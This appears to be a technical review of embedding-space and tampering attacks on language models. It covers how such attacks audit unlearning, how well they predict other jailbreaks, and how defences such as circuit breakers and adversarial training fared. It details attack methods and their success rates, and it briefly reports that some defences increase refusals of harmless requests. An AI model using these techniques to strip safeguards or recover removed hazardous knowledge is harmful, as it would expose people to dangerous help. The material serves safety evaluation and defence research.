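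Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small models, using prefix-tuning, a stronger method that adds free vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning did not teach a model trained to sort numbers in ascending order to sort them in descending order, while retraining its weights gave 85% accuracy. Another model had learned four tasks but was given no indication of which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%.

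Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model that had learned to sort and to add one could do both at once with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on an unfamiliar task, counting how often each number occurs in a list. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that for a single-layer model, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise.

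This fits the idea that free vectors mostly select from what a model can already do, but doesn't prove it for embedding suffixes. Petrov and colleagues note that their attention result does not cover free vectors placed after the request. Such vectors can take in information from the request as it passes through the layers, so their contribution can vary between requests. Their experiments also concern procedures such as sorting, whereas most unlearning tests ask for facts, and a vector can make a model output the name of a spider even if it can't teach the model to sort.

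### Does the objection apply to universal suffixes?

Chen and colleagues tuned a new suffix for every question and used the full answer as the target. The universal attacks on Harry Potter and TOFU differ in both respects. Their vectors depend only on the model's weights, the training questions, the starting point and the target openings. If none of these contains the spider's name, the search cannot put it in the vectors. Che and colleagues (2025) later chose universal attacks for their own tests for this reason.

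Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They note that text attacks often force only the start of an answer and hope the model continues, and say it is unclear whether this would be enough to recover specific unlearned passages. Their experiments with random strings don't settle the question, because a suffix tuned to make the model produce "Sure, the answer is" could only by luck lead it to continue with a random string that was never part of the suffix's target.

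The objection that the suffix itself supplies the answer invalidates an audit that tunes each suffix towards the expected answer, but not one that uses neutral targets and held-out questions. The correct answers about Harry Potter are therefore better evidence that the model still has the knowledge than any result from an individual suffix tuned on a full answer.

An older study shows that both conditions are necessary. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned free vectors to draw facts out of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They tuned the vectors on up to 1,000 known facts for each type of question, such as where a person was born, and tested them on facts about other people. The vectors raised accuracy to 48.6%, from 31.1% with hand-written prompts.

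They then ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, which contained no facts, and some of its answers were still correct. The vectors had learned which answers were common in the training set. For example, "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent something was on. A simple statistical classifier that used only the training facts, without a language model, got 24.6% of the test questions right. It had learned that organisations with "football" in their names often belong to FIFA, among other patterns.

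Zhong and colleagues therefore separated the test questions that such methods could answer from those they could not. On the harder questions, the tuned vectors still scored 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the hand-written prompts. Part of the improvement probably came from eliciting knowledge the model already had, but the raw scores overstated how much. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar effect in a randomly initialised GPT-2, where a tuned prefix apparently learned the most common label.

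In the book-continuation test, the vectors could learn parts of the answer, because their targets are real sentences from the book. The question-and-answer tests largely avoid this weakness. Every TOFU question has the same target, "Sure, the answer is", so the vectors can't learn which answers are common.

### What a neutral target leaves open

A neutral target can still teach the model a format. Without the attack, the unlearned Harry Potter model often failed to answer normally. In one sample it switched to computer code, and in another it produced blank lines. A suffix that made the model write direct, fluent answers would give it more chances to be right. This would still be elicitation for a question like the one about the spider, because good formatting doesn't supply the name Aragog. But format alone could account for some of the gain in a ROUGE score.

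Some evidence suggests that format isn't the main problem. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) measured the accuracy of unlearned models in two ways, from the answers they wrote and from the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. The two measures were strongly correlated, so a change of format probably wasn't hiding the models' knowledge. The study used text prompts, and the result might differ for embedding suffixes.

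The scoring can also supply the answer, even when the suffix can't. The judge has the correct answer, and a cumulative score counts a success if any output contains it. Selecting one of 100 outputs this way can supply up to 6.6 bits, and selecting one of 3,200 can supply up to 11.6. Either is more than enough to answer a yes-or-no question (1 bit) or choose among ten familiar names (3.3 bits). But a model with no knowledge of the books would still be unlikely to produce "Aragog" in 3,200 attempts.

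Measurements inside the models also suggest that the attacks draw out knowledge the models already have. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much information about the forgotten data remained in unlearned models' internal values. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attack, across several sizes and unlearning methods. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if the attacks only forced answers. But this is a correlation, and models that resist unlearning might be easier to attack for other reasons.

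A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the unlearned model may have lost the knowledge or the search may have found a poor suffix. For the same model, held-out success on Harry Potter fell from 28.6% with one vector to 16.7% with five. A low score from one suffix is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked.

### Controls that separate elicitation from answer-forcing

None of these studies combines all the controls needed to tell the two explanations apart.

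| Control | What it would detect | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Answers memorised from the training questions | Harry Potter, TOFU and the book test |
| A target that leaks nothing | Answers encoded in the suffix | Harry Potter and TOFU |
| A model that never had the knowledge | Gains from format, style or common answers | Chen and colleagues, but with full answers as targets |
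| Random strings | An attack that can force any text | Chen and colleagues, for individual suffixes |
| As many attempts without an attack | Gains from repeated guessing | Harry Potter |
| The opening words without a suffix | Gains from prefilling | None of these tests |

The most useful comparison would be with a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose a school teaches its AI maths tutor facts about an invented town and then makes it unlearn them. Researchers tune one universal suffix on the tutor that unlearned the facts and another on a copy that never learned them, using the same questions and the neutral target for both. They then test each suffix on held-out questions, allowing the same number of attempts with and without the attack.

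| Tutor | Correct without the attack | Correct with the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Never taught | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

In this invented result, 10 points of the gain come from effects that need no knowledge of the town, such as better formatting or lucky guesses. The remaining 30 points are the best estimate of what the suffix elicited. If both tutors had gained 40 points, the attack would have given no evidence about whether any knowledge survived.

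The researchers could check the whole procedure with random strings. They could give every house in the invented town a random eight-character code, teach neither tutor the codes, and include questions about them in the held-out set. Neither suffix should recover any code. If one did, an answer must have leaked into the targets, the training questions or the scoring.

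## Can the attack bound or predict how a model behaves under other attacks?

A developer might use an embedding attack to bound or predict the effects of attacks nobody has tried yet. A bound would mean that no text suffix could do more than the embedding suffix did. Prediction would work if models that resist embedding attacks also tend to resist others. The bound is nearly useless in practice. The predictions are moderately good for small models released up to 2024, but attacks that retrain the weights give a better estimate of the worst case.

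### A bound on a number nobody knows

An embedding attack with n vectors searches a set that includes every text suffix of n tokens, so its lowest possible loss can't be higher than theirs:

lowest L(s) over embeddings ≤ lowest L(s) over texts

Suppose someone proved that no five vectors placed after the soup request could bring the maths tutor's loss below 3. The probability of the target response would then be at most e⁻³, or about 5%, for every possible five-token suffix. The school would have this guarantee for trillions of suffixes without testing any of them.

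But a gradient search may stop before reaching the lowest loss, and the true minimum could be anywhere below the loss it finds. Suppose the search stops at a loss of 3, the true minimum over embeddings is 0.1, and the best text suffix has a loss of 0.5. These numbers satisfy the inequality, yet the text suffix gives the target response a probability of 61% on a model that seemed to withstand the embedding attack. A defence can make such misses more likely if it flattens the loss so that gradients no longer guide the search towards lower values.

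A search that succeeds completely doesn't produce a useful bound either. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attacked the embeddings of harmful requests on several models, including some they had trained to resist such attacks. When they removed the limit on the size of the changes, the loss fell to 0 on every model. The inequality then implies only that text attacks have a loss of at least 0, which is true of any attack on any model.

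The bound also covers only text suffixes of the same length in the same position, so a result for five vectors doesn't apply to suffixes of 20 tokens. It is weaker still for a universal suffix, because it limits only the average loss over many requests, and a text suffix tuned for one request may do much better on that request.

### Harm, rewording and conversation

Even if the minimum loss were known, it would only be a stand-in for harm. Suppose a text suffix gives the tutor a 30% chance of starting with the target response and a 60% chance of starting with "Lentil soup needs", and the tutor goes on to give the recipe in both cases. The loss is 1.2, and the pupil gets the recipe 90% of the time. An embedding suffix might reach a loss of 0.01 but make the tutor repeat the opening words until it runs out of space, so the pupil would get the recipe less often despite the much lower loss.

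Replacing the loss with a direct measure of harm would solve this problem in principle, because the most harmful answer that any embedding can produce is at least as harmful as the most harmful answer that any text can produce. But a judge would have to score the finished answer, and that score has no simple gradient. The search would therefore be harder, and the gap between the best suffix found and the best possible one would probably grow.

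Many attacks don't use a suffix. A pupil might write, "My homework is to double the quantities in a lentil soup recipe, so please list them first." This changes the request itself, so it isn't one of the inputs you can make by adding vectors after the original request. The same is true of an attack that leads up to the recipe over several turns of conversation.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B to withstand small changes to its embeddings, and the training reduced the success of GCG much more than that of PAIR. On 40 test requests, GCG, which adds a text suffix, succeeded 87.5% of the time before the training and 17.5% after. PAIR, which rewrites the request, succeeded 90% of the time before and 77.5% after.

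We can't conclude anything about other attacks when an embedding attack fails. If it succeeds, we know only that the model's worst-case behaviour is at least that bad when the attacker has the weights, because the vectors may not correspond to any text.

Real upper bounds do exist for narrower problems. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves one for systems that make a discrete decision, such as a model that judges which of two answers is better:

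V ≤ 1 − R

V is the system's vulnerability to attack, and R is the expected probability that its decision stays the same under small changes to the input. If R is 0.95, V is at most 0.05. The proof of this bound covers only attacks that make such small changes. For other attacks, the thesis offers a model fitted to experimental data. An embedding suffix of unlimited size is far from a small change, so the proof does not cover it.

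### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

One attack can predict how models behave under another, even if no theorem connects the two, as long as the models that are weak against one are usually weak against the other. The attack that takes less compute can then serve as a test for the other. An attack that succeeds on every model can't be used this way, because it gives them all the same score.

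Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for relationships between attacks in unlearning. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model from each training run. With one model released by other researchers, they had 65. They measured what each model still knew with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

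They ran 11 attacks on every model, all of them universal. Five changed only the text: GCG, two other automated token searches, a version of PAIR, and a prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal values. One changed the embeddings, one changed the internal values at a later layer, one removed 15% of the weights, and one retrained the model on harmless text. The last two fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training a small set of added weights (LoRA).

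Their embedding attack made changes of limited size to the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduced the questions, rather than adding a free suffix. The text attacks lie outside that set of changes, so the bounding argument doesn't apply, and any relationship between the attacks has to be established from the data.

Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores, called components, that reproduce the data as closely as possible. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. They conclude that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

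Some of this overlap may arise simply because versions saved early in training have unlearned little, which leaves less for any attack to recover than in later versions. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to models that had unlearned the biology well and kept their other abilities. Most of the 65 models are also stages of the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be.

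The embedding attack's success was positively correlated with that of the best text attack on each model. So was the success of changing internal values at a later layer, removing weights, and retraining on harmless text. A developer could therefore use any of these four attacks to get a rough idea of which unlearned models would be broken by text attacks.

Fine-tuning was more useful for a cautious estimate of the worst case. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks. This is an observed pattern that does not follow from how the attacks are defined, because a text attack on the original weights is not a special case of changing those weights. Che and colleagues compare this use of fine-tuning to engineers testing a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

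Tampering attacks often raised scores much more than text attacks did. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. Six of the unlearning methods produced models that could still write fluently, and the best version from each scored between 24% and 32% without an attack. The strongest text attack raised these scores to between 28% and 39%, while the strongest tampering attack raised them to between 57% and 71%. With circuit breaking, for example, the best text attack raised the score only from 26% to 28%, so someone who tried only text attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

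### A private attack and a different test

Some of the authors work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and had access to an attack that the institute keeps private. The other authors did not know how it worked, which made it a better stand-in for an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and Che and colleagues name only two tampering attacks, removing weights and retraining on harmless text, whose results still clearly correlated with those of the private attack. The embedding attack is not one of them, so its ability to predict other attacks was least clear on the test that most resembled a new threat.

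Che and colleagues also predicted the success of the strongest text attack from sets of other attacks. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks into the set improved the fit between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. These figures are given as r in the main text but as R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, in the corresponding chart. That share rose from 59% to 69% if the figures are r, or from 77% to 83% if they are R².

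Both improvements are modest, and the comparison favours tampering attacks. Each figure comes from the best set of predictors, and the options that allowed tampering attacks also included every text-only set, so allowing them could not lower the score. However, Che and colleagues point out that their text attacks resemble each other more than a new attack would resemble them, which makes text-only prediction look better than it should. The most accurate set of three predictors combined the embedding attack with two text attacks. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of text attacks, as opposed to the worst case.

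The relationship was also weak when the subject of the test changed. Success in recovering answers to the first set of questions did not strongly predict how models did on the institute's own questions about hazardous biology. A test might therefore give useful information about new attacks on the same knowledge but little about the same attack on different knowledge.

In a second experiment, on refusals rather than unlearning, Che and colleagues attacked nine fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, eight of which were meant to refuse harmful requests. Three components explained 96% of the variation, a less impressive result given that nine models can vary in at most eight independent directions. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and text attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out. Fine-tuning attacks still did at least as well as the best of the five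 text attacks on every model except one, which had been trained to comply with everything.

They also tested Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The success of tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed it. Fine-tuning, which gave the most cautious estimate in the unlearning experiments, therefore did not set an upper limit on the success of multi-turn attacks.

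### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also took very little computation. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough to undo the unlearning reliably, and that a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That step used 64 examples of non-hazardous biology text. The model could hardly have learned the answers from such a small amount of unrelated text, so it must still have had most of the knowledge.

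The appendix lists several fine-tuning runs of 25 or 50 steps, with 400 examples, which doesn't quite match the claim that all the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps. This doesn't affect the single-step result, but it makes it less certain that every recovery took so little training.

One method, TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks. But TAR also damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluent text. The resistance therefore has little practical value.

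By comparison, the embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. The attack that gave the best estimate of the worst case was therefore also among those that needed the least compute. An embedding attack has the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, so it can't succeed by training new information into the model. However, it came second to fine-tuning as an all-round stress test in these experiments.

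### Predicting the result of 727 attempts

The second large study concerns refusals. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) examined whether a quick test could replace a long series of attacks. They combined six text attacks: GCG, a model trained to generate GCG-style suffixes, another token search called BEAST, AutoDAN, PAIR, and a collection of prompts written by people. Together these produced 727 attempts for each of 300 harmful requests, or more than seven million attempts across 33 open-weight models.

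A request counted as a success if any of the 727 attempts worked. An attempt worked only if HarmBench's classifier and a second classifier both judged the answer harmful. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms.

Beyer and colleagues then tried three quick tests on the same models: sending the request with no attack, prefilling the start of an agreeable answer, and running an embedding attack. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request on an H100 graphics processor, against 1,731 seconds for the full series. For all 300 requests, that is 25 minutes per model instead of six days. The vectors appear to have been tuned separately for each request, so the study gives no direct evidence about universal suffixes.

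The abstract reports that direct prompting and embedding attacks predict the full result well, with a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94, using a thousandth of the compute. These figures come from different methods. The rank correlation and the thousandfold saving are for direct prompting, which took about a second. The linear correlation must be for embedding attacks, because direct prompting had a low linear correlation across model families. Embedding attacks used about 350 times less compute than the full series.

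A rank correlation measures how well a test puts the models in the right order. A linear correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, which matters for estimating the actual success rate. The following invented results for five maths tutors show how much the two correlations can differ.

| Tutor | Plain requests that succeed | Requests that succeed under the full series |
|---|---|---|
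| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 50% |
| C | 2% | 80% |
| D | 3% | 95% |
| E | 60% | 100% |

The plain requests rank the tutors in the same order as the full series, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation is only 0.55, because the difference between 0% and 3% on the plain requests corresponds to most of the range on the full series. The real models followed a similar pattern. Plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most of them, and the exceptions were models on which the full series succeeded almost every time.

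Such small percentages are hard to measure with few requests. If plain requests succeed 1% of the time on one model and 3% on another, a test with 20 requests has a 44% chance of finding no successes on either, which leaves the two models tied. With 300 requests, this almost never happens. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked the models better when they used fewer than 50 requests, and plain requests did better from 50 upwards. Embedding attacks gave a better linear fit regardless of the number of requests.

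If the only goal is to find which of several models is safest, a few hundred plain requests would therefore take less compute than an embedding attack and be slightly more accurate. The embedding attack is better for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed, or when there are only a few test requests. Beyer and colleagues expect plain requests to become less useful as models get safer, because measuring smaller success rates takes more requests.

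Unlike the bounding argument, this study covers attacks that are not suffixes. PAIR, AutoDAN and the human-written prompts can change the whole request, and the quick tests still predicted the combined result. However, the correlation was measured on this group of models and may not hold for a new one. If a developer trained a model specifically to pass the embedding test, the model could score well on that test and still be weak against rewording, as the Mistral model was.

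The sample is also limited because many of the 33 models are versions of the same few base models, including several that Beyer and colleagues made by training Llama 3 8B for different lengths of time. None of the 33 dates from after 2024. The series also contained no attacks that build up over a conversation.

### A correlation of 0.99 from four models

Xhonneux and colleagues report an even stronger correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss that models reached under embedding attacks during training and the loss GCG reached on the finished models. They suggest that embedding attacks could allow researchers to evaluate how well models resist text attacks with less computation.

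They don't state how many models this correlation is based on, but a correlation of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.0075 almost certainly comes from four. With four data points, the p-value equals 1 minus the size of the correlation, so a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With five points, a correlation that rounds to 0.99 would have a p-value below 0.003, and with three, the p-value would be about ten times higher than reported.

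All four models were versions of Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, trained with the same method under different settings. With only four points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.9925 runs from about 0.68 to nearly 1. The relationship is probably real for this model and training method, but four versions of one small model aren't enough to show that it holds for other models or methods.

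The comparison is also between two losses, so it doesn't measure whether the answers were harmful. GCG is the text attack most similar to an embedding suffix, since it minimises the same kind of loss. A high correlation between the two attacks is therefore less surprising than a correlation with attacks that rewrite the request would be.

### Estimating the worst case of an open-weight model

More recent work on open-weight models relies mostly on tampering attacks, especially fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to treat testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release, because ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case. It also recommends assessing the modified versions that others might make, for example by removing weights, merging the model with another, or steering its activations.

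Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain this emphasis in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off external filters and retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the process more laborious. If so, this attack can always succeed, and the useful measure is how much effort it takes.

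Hossain and colleagues found in TamperBench that the embedding attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that other attacks did more damage. On a harm score from 0 to 1, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one of nine tampering attacks. The strongest attack on 14 of the models was a form of fine-tuning that teaches the model to obey a particular kind of jailbreak prompt, which averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 to 0.82. A developer who relied on the embedding attack alone would therefore have underestimated the worst case.

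The same study shows why tests need to measure a model's abilities as well as its willingness to comply. When Hossain and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful, its accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The model would agree to almost anything, but it might no longer have been able to give useful help.

Withstanding one kind of tampering is weak evidence that a model will withstand others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. Earlier studies had not tested these defences against prefilling or against a weight edit that removes the refusal direction, although both attacks were well known and neither requires training.

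Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with access to a web browser, at biology.

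On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After the training, it scored above the approximate baseline for human experts. On most other tests it still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The hacking training made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

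Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from using the browser. An embedding suffix might have removed the refusals for far less money, but it would probably have done nothing for the hacking tasks, where there were no refusals to remove. An embedding attack measures how reliably a model refuses to use capabilities it already has, while an attacker with a large budget may also train it to do something new.

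Even this estimate is a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also note that they did not give competing open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what those models could do in the worst case.

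## Which defences have been tested against embedding attacks, and what happened?

Researchers have tested two main kinds of defence. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, looked strong in 2024 until other researchers improved the attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks computed against it, protects against small changes to the embeddings but not against unlimited ones. Both make many text attacks harder, but adversarial training often increases refusals of harmless requests.

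### Why text filters don't help

Many chatbot defences work on text, such as filters that look for gibberish or software that rewords a request before passing it to the model. An embedding suffix is added after the text has been turned into vectors, so these defences have no suffix text to check. A filter could still check the request itself, which the attack leaves unchanged. For example, the maths tutor's filter could block "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" without detecting the suffix.

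Filtering the output is even easier, because the tutor's answer is ordinary text. A filter could recognise a soup recipe however the attacker obtained it. But someone attacking a downloaded copy of the tutor would leave the filter out, so a defence against that attacker must be in the weights.

### What circuit breaking trains

Refusal training teaches a model to open with an apology, and a suffix that prevents the apology often gets the model to answer the harmful request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to stop the model even after it has started to answer. The method changes the internal values that the model produces while it processes harmful text, so that it can't continue coherently.

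The training uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones, and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are the original and new internal vectors for a harmful text, and g and g′ are those for an ordinary text. The cosine, cos(h, h′), is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4), a new vector of (4, 3) gives a cosine of 0.96, so the loss is still high, while (4, −3) gives a cosine of 0, and the first term can't fall any further. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

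For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the user's requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the answers. The model therefore learns to break down when it produces a harmful answer, whatever the input. In principle, this should work against embedding attacks and against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The table shows the attack success rates they reported, in per cent, using HarmBench's classifier and a manual check.

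| Attack | Mistral | Mistral-CB | Llama 3 | Llama 3-CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Changes to internal values | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The defence reduced an embedding attack's success rate from four in five requests to one in ten. Schwinn and colleagues later described the original results as nearly zero success for nearly all attacks, which slightly overstates the defence's effect. The models' scores on general tests of ability fell by less than 1%. On a sample of real user conversations, unnecessary refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

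Zou and colleagues also tested adding a detector to an unmodified model, which reads the model's internal values and stops harmful answers. The better of two detectors limited the embedding attack's success rate to 13.0% on Mistral and 12.2% on Llama 3. They acknowledge that attacks can generally defeat such detectors easily, and that they did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

### From 10% to 100%

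A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested the same two models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They doubted the original result because, in other areas of machine learning, attacks with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. When such an attack fails, the most likely explanation is a poor search.

The original attack was very sensitive to its step size. Schwinn and Geisler changed the update rule and the starting point, neither of which required more computation, and the success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral-CB and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3-CB. When they also judged 20 answers per request instead of one, it reached 100% on both models without further tuning.

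The last increase comes from a cumulative success rate, so some of it could be due to repeated attempts rather than the suffix. But repeated attempts alone don't bring the rate close to 100%. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 with circuit breaking gave harmful answers to only 13% of unmodified requests, even with several answers sampled per request.

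Schwinn and Geisler also checked the judge by hand. Of 20 answers it had labelled harmful, one was harmless, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 it had labelled harmless, three were harmful. Zou and colleagues had published their code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the re-evaluation.

Schwinn and Geisler collected one answer every five steps, so 20 answers imply a run of about 100 steps. A long search may not be necessary, because this run reached the same 100% as the 2,000-step run in the later paper by Schwinn and colleagues. The original test's weaknesses were its settings and the number of answers counted.

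Circuit breaking provided less protection than the first test suggested, but it isn't unusually weak, since the same attack also succeeded on every request with Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Anyone reporting that a model withstands embedding attacks should have tried several update rules, step sizes and starting points, and should say how many answers per request they judged.

### A newer version, and a disagreement between judges

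Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extended circuit breaking. Circuit breaking moves the internal values for harmful text away from where they were, but doesn't specify where they should go. The new method also pulls them towards each other and pushes them away from the values for ordinary text. It uses a triplet loss:

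max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here a is an internal vector for harmful text, p is the average of the new harmful vectors, n is the original version of a, and d is a distance. The loss reaches zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. If d(a, p) is 2, d(a, n) is 3 and m is 4, the loss is 3, and training continues until the gap between the two distances grows from 1 to 4. A matching loss keeps the vectors for ordinary text near their original positions. One version of the defence also trains against attacks on the model's internal values.

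Simko and colleagues ran embedding attacks on 41 requests with six settings, and kept the most harmful answer to each request. They judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier and with StrongREJECT, a model that scores how harmful an answer is. The table gives the success rates in per cent for Llama 3, including those for RepBend, another defence based on internal values.

| Defence | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT | GCG, HarmBench |
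|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 90.2 | 29.3 | 2.9 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 2.9 |
| Triplet | 65.9 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Triplet with attacks in training | 75.6 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

HarmBench's classifier counted 37 successful attacks on circuit breaking, while StrongREJECT counted 12. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's classifier often decides from the first few words, even when the rest is nonsense, and they show a practically harmless answer that it marked as harmful. This matters more for circuit breaking than for most defences, because a model that has "broken" may still begin with the target response before it becomes incoherent. If StrongREJECT is more accurate, circuit breaking still prevented many useful answers in this test, although the embedding attack reliably got the model to start complying.

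That doesn't overturn the re-evaluation, in which Schwinn and Geisler read some of the answers themselves and used a different attack. Simko and colleagues used a variant of the attack from the original circuit-breaking paper, which had underestimated the success rate. They tried six settings to compensate, and which defence looked stronger depended on the setting. As scored by StrongREJECT, one setting succeeded on 20% of requests with RepBend and 2% with circuit breaking, while another succeeded on 2% with RepBend and 12% with circuit breaking.

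The best result, a 4.9% attack success rate, represents two requests out of 41, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%. This is promising, especially since the model kept its scores on general tests, while RepBend's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 49%. But it isn't a reliable measure of the worst case until someone has attacked the model as hard as Schwinn and Geisler attacked circuit breaking. Simko and colleagues say that more settings and more attempts could produce high success rates.

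### Training against embedding attacks

Adversarial training involves attacking the model during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. R2D2, a method published with HarmBench, did this with GCG suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues instead used embedding attacks, which are faster, and called their main method CAT, for continuous adversarial training.

In general, adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

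minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ), over all permitted changes δ ]

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the damage that the strongest permitted attack can do. For a chat model, Xhonneux and colleagues look for the δ that makes one particular harmful answer, ŷ, most likely. They then update the weights using three losses:

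- the toward loss, −log p(y | x + δ), which is low when the attacked model gives a safe answer y,
- the away loss, log p(ŷ | x + δ), which is low when the attacked model is unlikely to give the harmful answer, and
- the utility loss, −log p(yᵤ | xᵤ), which is low when the model still gives good answers yᵤ to ordinary requests xᵤ.

Suppose that, under attack, the maths tutor apologises with probability 0.01 and starts the soup recipe with probability 0.6. The toward loss is 4.6 and the away loss is −0.5. Training changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.001, which lowers the toward loss to 0.05 and the away loss to −6.9. The away loss keeps falling without limit as the recipe's probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained to a very low away loss stopped answering harmless requests, so they added a cut-off, usually at −5. They also trained on seven ordinary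 examples for every harmful one.

Xhonneux and colleagues always use "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer. This is convenient but might be a weakness, since Labunets found such uniform refusals easier to disable. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test for this.

The attack used during training is much weaker than an embedding suffix. It only shifts the embeddings of the request and adds no vectors. Each embedding can move by at most 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding, depending on the model, though an appendix lists 0.3 for two of the models. The attack takes ten steps.

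### Cost and results

One attack takes 20 forward and backward passes with this method and 2,570 with R2D2, which is 128.5 times as many. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes at least 299 times as many passes. That figure is for CAPO, a variant that compares the model's preferences with those of the original model and needs no ordinary training examples. For CAT, their counts give a ratio of about 708. Smaller batches and fewer training steps also contribute to these larger ratios, so replacing GCG explains only part of the difference.

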